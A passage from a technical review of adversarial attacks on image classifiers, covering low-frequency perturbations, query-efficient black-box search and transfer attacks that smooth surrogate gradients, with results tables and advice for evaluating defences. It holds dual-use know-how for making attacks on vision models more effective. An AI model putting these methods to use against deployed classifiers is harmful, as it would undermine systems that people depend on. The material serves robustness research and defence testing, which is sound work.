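Restricting the attack only made it less successful. Sharma and colleagues suggest this is because CIFAR-10 images are too small to have a rich frequency spectrum. The network misclassifies 12.9% of clean images. If the success rates include these, the unrestricted attack adds 41.7 percentage points, and an attack restricted to the lowest-frequency 6.3% of coefficients adds 24.1, or 58% as many. These results are compatible with the finding that low frequencies are the most effective band against robust CIFAR-10 networks,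 since Maiya and colleagues, who reported it, compared bands with each other and not with an unrestricted attack.

### Low-frequency search without the gradient

An attacker who can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs has to find a useful direction for perturbing an image by trial and error. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, reduced the number of queries two such attacks need by restricting their random trial steps to low frequencies.

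The boundary attack starts from a noise image that the network misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original photograph, keeping only the steps after which the image is still misclassified. Against a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, the frequency restriction lowered the median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. Part of this reduction arises because the modified attack needs one query per iteration and the original needs two. The number of iterations fell by a factor of about 1.8. The second attack, based on natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates the gradient by adding random noise to the image many times and weighting each noise pattern by the resulting loss. The median number of queries it needed to reach a chosen wrong class fell from 22,389 to 12,444, also a factor of 1.8.

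So low frequencies helped against an undefended network, which Sharma and colleagues did not find. The results differ because the attackers have different information. An attacker with the gradient already knows the best local direction, so a restriction can only remove options. The effect of random steps depends on how well a typical step lines up with the gradient. Suppose a band contains d′ of the d coefficients and a share s of the energy of the gradient g. A random step of length 1 within the band typically changes the loss by ‖g‖·√(s/d′), compared with ‖g‖/√d for a step over all frequencies. The restriction therefore multiplies the typical change by √(s·d/d′). If the energy were spread evenly, s would equal d′/d and this factor would be 1, so a smaller search space alone does not help.

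One of Guo and colleagues' experiments allows a rough estimate of s. They ran an attack that has full access to the gradient and looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. When restricted to the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the coefficients, it still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared size of the perturbation rose 2.5-fold. If the classifier were linear near each image, the squared size would be proportional to 1/s, so this band would hold about 40% of the gradient's energy, and random steps within it would be about five times as effective as unrestricted ones. This is only an approximation, because real decision boundaries curve and the figures average over many images, but the gradient of a standard ImageNet classifier evidently has far more low-frequency energy than white noise would.

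Restricting the attack to low frequencies also helped against preprocessing. When JPEG compression or colour-depth reduction was applied to images before they reached the network, the original boundary attack made no progress. After 30,000 queries, the low-frequency version had reduced the average squared perturbation to about the level that Guo and colleagues count as a success.

### Does the weakness persist in newer robust networks?

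Sharma and colleagues' strongest claim, that defended networks are about as vulnerable as undefended ones, doesn't seem to hold for networks trained directly against PGD. Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training on ImageNet helped at low frequencies too, though they used a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the competition's, and a different training method.

AutoAttack results lead to the same conclusion. Low-frequency perturbations within a budget are a subset of all perturbations within it, so the worst low-frequency attack can't be worse than the worst attack overall. The adversarially trained Swin-B in the previous section kept 56.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 0% for its standard counterpart. If AutoAttack comes close to the worst case, the adversarially trained network should keep at least roughly that accuracy against low-frequency attacks of the same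 size. This argument doesn't cover attacks at 16/255, four times the training budget.

In 2025, filtering and swapping experiments by Chen and colleagues on robust CIFAR-10 networks supported a weaker claim, that the remaining vulnerability of robust networks lies mostly at low and middle frequencies. They recommend that further work on such networks focus on this range. However, filtering or swapping the frequencies of a finished perturbation can underestimate a network's vulnerability in a band, because an attack optimised within that band from the start might be stronger.

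Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, apply frequency-selective attacks to vision transformers, and *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) considers such attacks on classifiers that first clean the image with a diffusion model.

### Fog, contrast and compression

Yin and colleagues measured the difference between corrupted and clean images and found that fog and reduced contrast act mainly at low frequencies, while added noise contains relatively more high-frequency energy. If robust networks rely on low frequencies, fog and reduced contrast should harm them most. Krishnamachari and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 on 25 ImageNet classes, at the second of five severity levels, seem to confirm this.

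| Training | Clean | Fog | Reduced contrast | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% | 79.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8% | 35.0% | 27.1% | 71.4% |
| Regularised towards low frequencies | 83.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% | 75.5% |
| Regularised towards an even spectrum | 88.5% | 59.7% | 53.0% | 78.1% |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 31 points under fog and 22 under reduced contrast, and raises it by 5 under JPEG compression. A low-frequency gradient can't be the whole reason for the losses, because the network regularised towards low frequencies (fourth row) does slightly better than the standard one on both fog and contrast. Training with Gaussian noise barely changes the gradient's spectrum, yet it lowers accuracy by 10 points under fog and 14 under reduced contrast.

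The size of the gradient may matter more than its spectrum here. Lowering the contrast pulls pixel values towards a common level, so images of different classes become more alike. To tell them apart, a network has to respond strongly to small differences, and adversarial training penalises such responses. Noise training also penalises them in a linear model, whereas the Fourier penalties do not constrain the gradient's size. Testing this explanation would require comparing gradient norms with fog and contrast accuracy across many networks.

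The evidence from CIFAR-10 is mixed. Averaged over all severities, Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 73% under fog, compared with 90% for the standard network. Under reduced contrast the scores were 77% and 82%, but the robust network was already 9 points less accurate on clean images, so reducing contrast lowered its accuracy by less. Training a network with a low-pass filter in front of it lowered accuracy from 90% to 82% under fog and from 82% to 69% under reduced contrast. Relying on low frequencies can therefore reduce accuracy under these corruptions, although the regularised ImageNet network avoided this loss.

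Matching a corruption's spectrum doesn't reproduce its effect either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. The network's heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy under the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog has spatial structure that the noise lacks. Both Yin and colleagues and Maiya and colleagues found that training on low-frequency perturbations protects against those frequencies, though in Yin and colleagues' experiment the protection didn't transfer to fog. Maiya and colleagues mistakenly cite that work as claiming that such training doesn't protect against low frequencies, and present their own band-limited training as a counterexample.

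### Choosing the bands when testing a defence

A sensible way to test a defence is to measure the spectrum and norm of its input gradient, and then attack the bands where the gradient is concentrated. For an adversarially trained network, these are usually low frequencies. Perturbations made for a standard CIFAR-10 network would mostly test the frequencies where such a defence is strongest. If the defence includes a preprocessor, the gradient has to be computed through both the preprocessor and the classifier, or the measurement describes only the classifier.

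The other bands still need testing because a spectrum shows only relative sensitivity. A network with a very large gradient can be vulnerable even in a band that holds 1% of the energy. Evaluators should report the lowest accuracy across the bands, since an average hides a weakness in a single band. The comparison is easier to interpret if the bands have equal numbers of coefficients. An L2 budget or a mask on the finished perturbation also helps, because it prevents sign steps from spreading energy outside the band.

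The restricted attacks also provide a check on the unrestricted one. The unrestricted attack can use any band-limited perturbation within the budget, so if a restricted attack succeeds more often, the unrestricted attack has failed to find the worst case. This happened in Sharma and colleagues' single-step results against the adversarially trained network. When this happens, the evaluator should add steps or random starting points to the unrestricted attack before reporting robust accuracy.

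Perturbations with the same L-infinity budget are not equally visible at all frequencies. Sharma and colleagues found that at 16/255 their low-frequency perturbations were plainly visible and unrestricted ones were not, although people could still recognise the objects. Maiya and colleagues describe low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets as imperceptible, but their main experiments on those datasets used 4/255. A network's failure on low-frequency perturbations at 16/255 therefore doesn't show that it is vulnerable to changes people can't see.

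## Transfer attacks and the smoothing of gradients

An attacker who can't compute a classifier's gradient can compute a perturbation on a different network, the surrogate, and try it on the classifier, the target. Many of these transfer attacks smooth the surrogate's gradient before using it. On ImageNet, a common form of smoothing makes attacks more successful from standard surrogates and less successful from robust ones.

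### How attackers smooth the gradient

A perturbation can fit its surrogate so closely that it fails on other networks. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) computed perturbations on Inception-v3 with a budget of 15/255. A single gradient-sign step fooled Inception-v3 on 64.6% of images and a related network, Inception-v4, on 23.5%. Taking many small steps fooled Inception-v3 on 99.9% of images but Inception-v4 on only 14.8%. Xie and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training images that don't carry over to new ones.

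Xie and colleagues' remedy is input diversity. At each step, with probability p, the attack randomly resizes the image, pads it with zeros at a random position and computes the gradient through both operations. They used p = 0.5 and enlarged 299-pixel images by up to about 10%. The attack's success rate on Inception-v4 rose from 14.8% to 35.5%. Adding momentum raised it to 63.9%, compared with 36.6% for momentum alone. Each step uses only one random version of the image, so the averaging happens over successive steps.

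Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, start from a weighted sum of the losses on many slightly shifted copies of the image. To avoid computing a gradient for every copy, they assume that the gradient at a shifted image is nearly the same array as the gradient at the original. The gradient of the sum is then

W * g,

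where g is the original gradient, W is a small grid of weights and * means convolution. This amounts to blurring the gradient.

Translation invariance doesn't justify that assumption. If the loss stayed exactly the same when an image was shifted, the gradient would shift with the image. Shifting each copy's gradient back would then recover the original gradient, and averaging them would cause no blur. The method is easier to understand as a low-pass filter. Dong and colleagues' main kernel is a 15 × 15 Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 4 pixels. On a 299-pixel image, it halves the amplitude of stripes with about 16 cycles across the image and removes nearly everything above 30 cycles, though an image that size can hold up to 149.

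The blur raised the average success rate of a single-step attack crafted on Inception-v3 from 11.8% to 24.8% across eight defences, at a budget of 16/255. Several of these defences came from the 2017 competition, and Sharma and colleagues found that such defences were weak against low-frequency perturbations. The blur may therefore have helped by shifting the perturbation to the frequencies where the targets were most sensitive, as well as by removing peculiarities of the surrogate. Dong and colleagues used a smaller 7 × 7 kernel against standard targets.

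Long, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Domain Model Augmentation for Adversarial Attack*, instead alter the image's spectrum to imitate attacking a more varied set of surrogate models. According to Jiang and Chen, the method adds Gaussian noise to the image, randomly scales down its cosine coefficients and averages the gradients over many copies altered this way.

Convolution reduces a gradient's roughness, and averaging over altered images reduces the effect of its instability. Input diversity partly does both. It reduces roughness because resizing computes each new pixel from several old ones, and the gradient passes back through that calculation.

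The early evidence for smoothing came mostly from standard surrogates. Dong and colleagues used only these, and Xie and colleagues included adversarially trained surrogates only when they attacked several networks at once.

### Measuring the stability of a gradient

The formula for local gradient consistency, with K altered copies of the image, is

LGC(x) = (1/K) · Σ cos( g(x), g(x + ξ_k) ).

Here g(x) is the loss gradient at x, and each ξ_k is random noise of up to 1/255 per pixel value. Jiang and Chen use five noisy copies. A value of 1 means the gradient keeps its direction under this noise.

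They also define a signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the gradient near an image is μ + η, where μ is a fixed signal and η is random noise with mean zero and variance σ² in each of the n entries. The ratio is

ρ = ‖μ‖² / (nσ²).

If the gradients at two nearby images have independent noise, their average dot product is ‖μ‖², because the noise terms average to zero. The average squared length of each gradient is ‖μ‖² + nσ². The consistency ratio is the average dot product divided by the average squared length, which equals ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ = ‖μ‖²/(nσ²). For a standard ResNet-50, ρ is about 1.0 and the ratio is 0.50, so half of the gradient's average squared length is noise. For Engstrom's robust ResNet-50, ρ is about 37 and the ratio is 0.97. The consistency ratio differs from LGC, which is about 0.64 for the standard ResNet-50.

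"Noise" here means instability rather than roughness. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B have similar high-frequency ratios, but their local gradient consistencies differ greatly, as do their signal-to-noise ratios (0.2 and 4.7).

### Input diversity with standard and robust surrogates

Jiang and Chen tested input diversity on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a ten-step attack with momentum and a budget of 16/255. At every step (p = 1), they shrank each image by up to 10% and padded it back to its original size. The surrogates were a standard ResNet-50 and Engstrom's robust ResNet-50. All four targets were standard networks. The table gives the share of images that each target misclassified.

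| Target | Standard surrogate, plain | Standard surrogate, with diversity | Robust surrogate, plain | Robust surrogate, with diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9% | 66.5% | 86.0% | 80.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9% | 49.2% | 82.3% | 75.5% |
| Swin-B | 40.9% | 54.1% | 68.6% | 55.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 50.7% |
| Average | 44.0% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 65.7% |

Input diversity raises success by 14.6 points on average for the standard surrogate and lowers it by 10.3 for the robust one. Each surrogate's change has the same sign for every target, and all eight differences are too large to be explained by the choice of images. The robust surrogate does better overall even with input diversity. As p rises from 0 to 1, success increases steadily for the standard surrogate and falls steadily for the robust one. Jiang and Chen call this the scissors effect, after the shape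 of the two curves.

A budget of 16/255 complicates the interpretation. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that perturbations this large can cause errors simply by damaging the image, even if the two networks share no weakness. They recommend a budget of 4/255, or attacks that must produce a chosen wrong class. Jiang and Chen ran both checks. At 4/255, input diversity still helped the standard surrogate by 14.6 points but hurt the robust one by only 2.9. In attacks aimed at a chosen class, it again helped the standard surrogate and hurt the robust one, but no attack succeeded on more than 5.2% of images.

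The effect is also smaller on CIFAR-10. Two robust surrogates lost 8.4 and 7.1 points at p = 1, while a standard ResNet-18 gained up to 3.9 points at p = 0.4 and almost nothing at p = 1.

Jiang and Chen's paper is a recent preprint and needs independent replication. Its own results show that the size of the effect can depend heavily on the implementation. In a second software library, with different defaults for the number of steps, step size and preprocessing, input diversity lowered the success of attacks from Engstrom's network against Swin-B by 1.7 points instead of 13.1, and raised the success of those from the standard surrogate by 0.2 points instead of 13.2. Jiang and Chen used that library to add input diversity to ten published attacks. This lowered the success of all ten from the robust surrogate and raised that of nine from the standard one, but many of the individual differences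 were too small to distinguish from chance. Because the attacks shared images and networks, they provided only about as much evidence as four or five independent ones.

### Resizing, shifting and blurring

Jiang and Chen applied resizing and shifting separately and together to find out which part of input diversity causes the damage. In this experiment, they enlarged the images instead of shrinking them. The table shows average attack success over two standard and four robust surrogates, each tested on three targets.

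| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing only | Shifting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| Robust | 73.5% | 64.0% | 71.4% | 61.5% |

For robust surrogates, resizing weakens the attack by an average of 9.7 points (9.5 by itself and 9.9 when the attack also shifts the image), while shifting weakens it by an average of 2.3. For standard surrogates, both operations help, and shifting helps about twice as much. On these figures, an attacker who doesn't know how the surrogate was trained could shift without resizing, which would keep most of the benefit for standard surrogates and avoid most of the harm for robust ones.

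Blurring seems to cause part of the harm. The robust surrogate lost 10.4 points with bilinear interpolation, the usual way of computing the resized pixels, but only 5.1 with bicubic interpolation, which preserves more fine detail. The choice of interpolation made little difference to the standard surrogate. Dong and colleagues' convolution, which blurs without random resizing, lowered the success of Engstrom's network against Swin-B from 67.6% to 49.2%, while input diversity at p = 0.5 lowered it only to 60.7%.

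Blurring the gradients of robust surrogates weakens transfer attacks, which Jiang and Chen attribute to those gradients already being low-frequency. This can't be the full explanation, because a low-pass filter barely changes a pattern that contains only low frequencies. The gradients must also contain finer detail that helps the attack and that the blur removes. Object edges are a likely candidate, because robust ImageNet gradients tend to concentrate there, but Jiang and Chen did not test this.

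The rest of the harm probably comes from changes in the gradient itself. Jiang and Chen applied the linear part of the resize to each original gradient and compared the result with the true average gradient over resized images. The difference was 1.04 to 1.28 times as long as the original gradient. Input diversity therefore does much more than filter the original gradient, because the network's gradient changes substantially when the object changes size or position. For Engstrom's network, they estimate a cosine similarity of only about 0.52 between the original signal and the average signal over resized images, even though its gradient is stable under tiny pixel noise, with a local gradient consistency of 0.98.

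### Why slightly robust surrogates transfer best

To see how the effect changes with the degree of robustness, Jiang and Chen used a series of ResNet-50 networks from Salman's group that differ only in their adversarial training budget. The columns marked "plain" give attack success without input diversity, and the others give the change in percentage points from adding it.

| Training budget | Swin-B target, plain | Change | ViT-B target, plain | Change |
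|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2% | +13.0 | 34.4% | +16.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | −5.5 | 91.8% | −0.7 |
| 1/255 | 86.0% | −6.9 | 90.0% | +0.1 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | −12.5 | 87.8% | −5.7 |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | −10.9 | 78.8% | −7.4 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | −6.6 | 62.6% | −9.7 |

Adversarially training the surrogate with even the smallest budget more than doubles the success of the plain attack. Larger budgets then reduce it, and against Swin-B the network trained at 8/255 is hardly a better surrogate than the standard one. Input diversity stops helping by 0.5/255, but it starts to clearly hurt attacks on ViT-B only at 2/255.

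Others had already found that plain transfer peaks when the surrogate is slightly robust. According to Jiang and Chen, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) showed in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that slightly robust surrogates are better for attacks aimed at a chosen class. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explained the peak as a trade-off. Adversarial training makes the surrogate model smoother (a separate property from the spatial frequency of its gradient), which helps transfer, but strong adversarial training also makes its gradients less similar to the target's. They conjecture that the gradients become less similar because stronger attacks during training shift the distribution of training images further from that of ordinary images.

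The gradient measurements fit such a trade-off. Local gradient consistency rises from 0.65 for the standard network to 0.99 at a training budget of 0.5/255, then stays at 0.98 or above up to 4/255. Between those two budgets, success against Swin-B falls from 88.4% to 62.2%. Greater stability might explain the initial rise in transfer success, but the later decline needs another explanation, possibly that the source network's gradient becomes less similar to the target's.

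### Removing noise and adding distortion

Jiang and Chen's explanation is that input diversity, which averages gradients over resized images, cancels noise but also distorts the gradient by changing its direction. A standard surrogate's gradients are noisy enough for the noise reduction to outweigh the distortion, while a robust surrogate's have almost no noise to remove.

A simplified version of their model shows how this can reverse the effect. Suppose the useful direction for the attack is the signal μ. Resizing turns the signal so that its cosine similarity with μ falls to c, and averaging reduces the noise energy, relative to the signal's, to a fraction q of its earlier value. The alignment between the attack and μ is then

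- without input diversity: √(ρ / (ρ + 1))
- with input diversity: c · √(ρ / (ρ + q)).

For c = 0.9 and q = 0.05, input diversity raises the alignment from 0.71 to 0.88 at ρ = 1 but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.90 at ρ = 37. The alignment is the same with and without input diversity when ρ = (c² − q)/(1 − c²), which is 4 here. Without noise, any change of direction must reduce the alignment, so the model's prediction for very robust surrogates follows almost directly from its assumptions.

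To test the explanation, Jiang and Chen measured noise and displacement for 15 ImageNet networks. They averaged the gradients of 20 randomly resized and padded versions of each image. The noise column below gives the variance of that average divided by the variance of a single ordinary gradient. The displacement column gives the length of the difference between the averaged and original gradients, divided by the length of the original.

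| Surrogate | Training | ρ | Noise | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Standard | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16 | Standard | 10.1 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Engstrom (ResNet-50) | Adversarial, 4/255 | 37.3 | 1.38 | 0.92 |
| Salman (ResNet-50) | Adversarial, 0.5/255 | 68.6 | 3.17 | 1.03 |
| Mo (ViT-B) | Adversarial, 8/255 | 6,502 | 134.5 | 0.59 |
| Salman (ResNet-50) | Adversarial, 8/255 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

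Averaging reduced the noise for all six standard networks. It increased the noise for eight of the nine robust ones, because the random resizing added more variation than there was originally. Displacement was similar in the two groups, averaging 0.98 for standard networks and 0.85 for robust ones. The explanation predicts this pattern.

However, similar displacement doesn't mean similar distortion, because removing noise also displaces the gradient. In the signal-and-noise model, removing all the noise without any distortion would displace the gradient by √(1/(1 + ρ)), which is 0.71 for the standard ResNet-50 but only 0.16 for Engstrom's network. More of the robust network's displacement is therefore likely to be harmful.

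The large noise ratios also overstate the effect. Mo's network starts with so little noise that even a 134-fold increase brings it to only about 2% of the signal's energy. It matters more that the attack uses one random version per step instead of 20. With a single version, the noise for Engstrom's network would be about 28 times its original level, or roughly three quarters of the signal's energy. For the standard ResNet-50, the noise would stay at about its original level, so any reduction has to come from averaging over the attack's steps.

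The noise ratio doesn't predict how much each robust surrogate loses with input diversity. Mo's network has by far the highest ratio, but it lost only 6.1 points against Swin-B, compared with 12.3 for Engstrom's. Displacement matches the losses somewhat better. In the Swin-B test, two robust networks with displacements above 0.9 lost 11 to 12 points, and three with displacements between 0.59 and 0.71 lost 4 to 6. But in Salman's series, the loss varies from 5.5 to 12.5 points with no clear relation to displacement.

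### Where the explanation fails

The network that Salman's group trained at 8/255 contradicts the explanation most directly. Its gradient is as noisy as a standard network's, and averaging removes nearly all of the noise, so input diversity should help. Instead, it makes the attack 6.6 points worse against Swin-B and 9.7 points worse against ViT-B. Jiang and Chen suggest that a ResNet-50 is too small to train well at this budget, since its accuracy on clean images drops from 76.1% to 54.5%. That might explain the noisy gradient, but not why removing the noise fails to help.

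The second failure concerns Long and colleagues' frequency augmentation. Adding input diversity to this attack lowered the robust surrogate's success from 41.8% to 26.2%, the largest loss among the ten attacks. Jiang and Chen thought that the augmentation might already be filtering out noise, leaving even less for input diversity to remove. Before measuring the consistency of the surrogate's gradient, they recorded a prediction that the augmentation would raise it. Instead, on Engstrom's network, the consistency ratio fell from 0.974 to between 0.13 and 0.42, depending on the strength of the augmentation. According to the explanation, a less consistent gradient should have made input diversity more useful.

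Input diversity had little effect on CIFAR-100. At the usual resize setting, it changed the results of six robust surrogates and one standard one by between −0.1 and +1.5 points, and most of the robust surrogates gained slightly. The small images may be one reason, but every target in this test was also robust. On CIFAR-10, where the images are the same size, input diversity lowered one robust surrogate's result by 6.8 points against a standard target and made almost no difference (+0.1) against a robust one. The harm may therefore depend on the combination of surrogate and target.

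Jiang and Chen also tried to use the measured noise and distortion to calculate the point at which input diversity should start to hurt attacks from each network. The calculation predicted harm for each of seven surrogates that they had not previously attacked from, but five of them gained between 9.8 and 23.3 points. The calculation used averages of 20 versions, while the attack uses one, so this is a failure of the prediction method more than a disproof of the model. However, the model still cannot predict results for individual networks.

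The experiments don't settle whether stability or spatial frequency matters more, because only five networks gained, which is far too few, and the sets of targets differed slightly. Across those five networks, all of them standard, the gain has a correlation of −0.82 with local gradient consistency and +0.77 with the high-frequency ratio, so it tracks roughness about as closely as instability. Without Swin-B, the correlation with consistency changes sign, to +0.24, while the correlation with the high-frequency ratio is still +0.74. Measuring the spectrum of Salman's 8/255 network would help separate the two explanations. If its gradient is unstable but smooth, the harm to that network would point to frequency content instead of stability.

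### What this means for testing defences

Researchers use transfer attacks to test defences when they can't compute the defended system's gradient. The defence's measured accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack, so a weaker attack makes it look more robust. In the main ImageNet experiment, the four targets kept an average accuracy of 24.0% against the plain attack from the robust surrogate and 34.3% when the attack included input diversity, a smoothing step. An evaluator who left input diversity on by default would have overstated the targets' robustness by about 10 percentage points.

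Those targets were undefended, however. The small effects on CIFAR suggest that the error could be much smaller for adversarially trained targets, and Jiang and Chen report no ImageNet test in which both surrogate and target were robust.

One proposed rule is to measure the surrogate's local gradient consistency and turn input diversity off when it exceeds 0.92. With the threshold fixed in advance, the rule correctly predicted whether input diversity would help or hurt for all seven newly tested ImageNet surrogates, although one of the effects was too small to distinguish from zero. Over 27 combinations of network and dataset, it was right 21 times. Turning input diversity off for every adversarially trained surrogate was also right 21 times, so the measurement is mainly useful when the surrogate's training history is unknown.

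An evaluator can avoid relying on either rule by running the attack with and without smoothing and counting an image as vulnerable if either version makes the target misclassify it. This roughly doubles the computation on the surrogate. If the evaluator can run only one version, the plain attack is the safer default for an adversarially trained surrogate, and the evaluator should report which smoothing steps were on.
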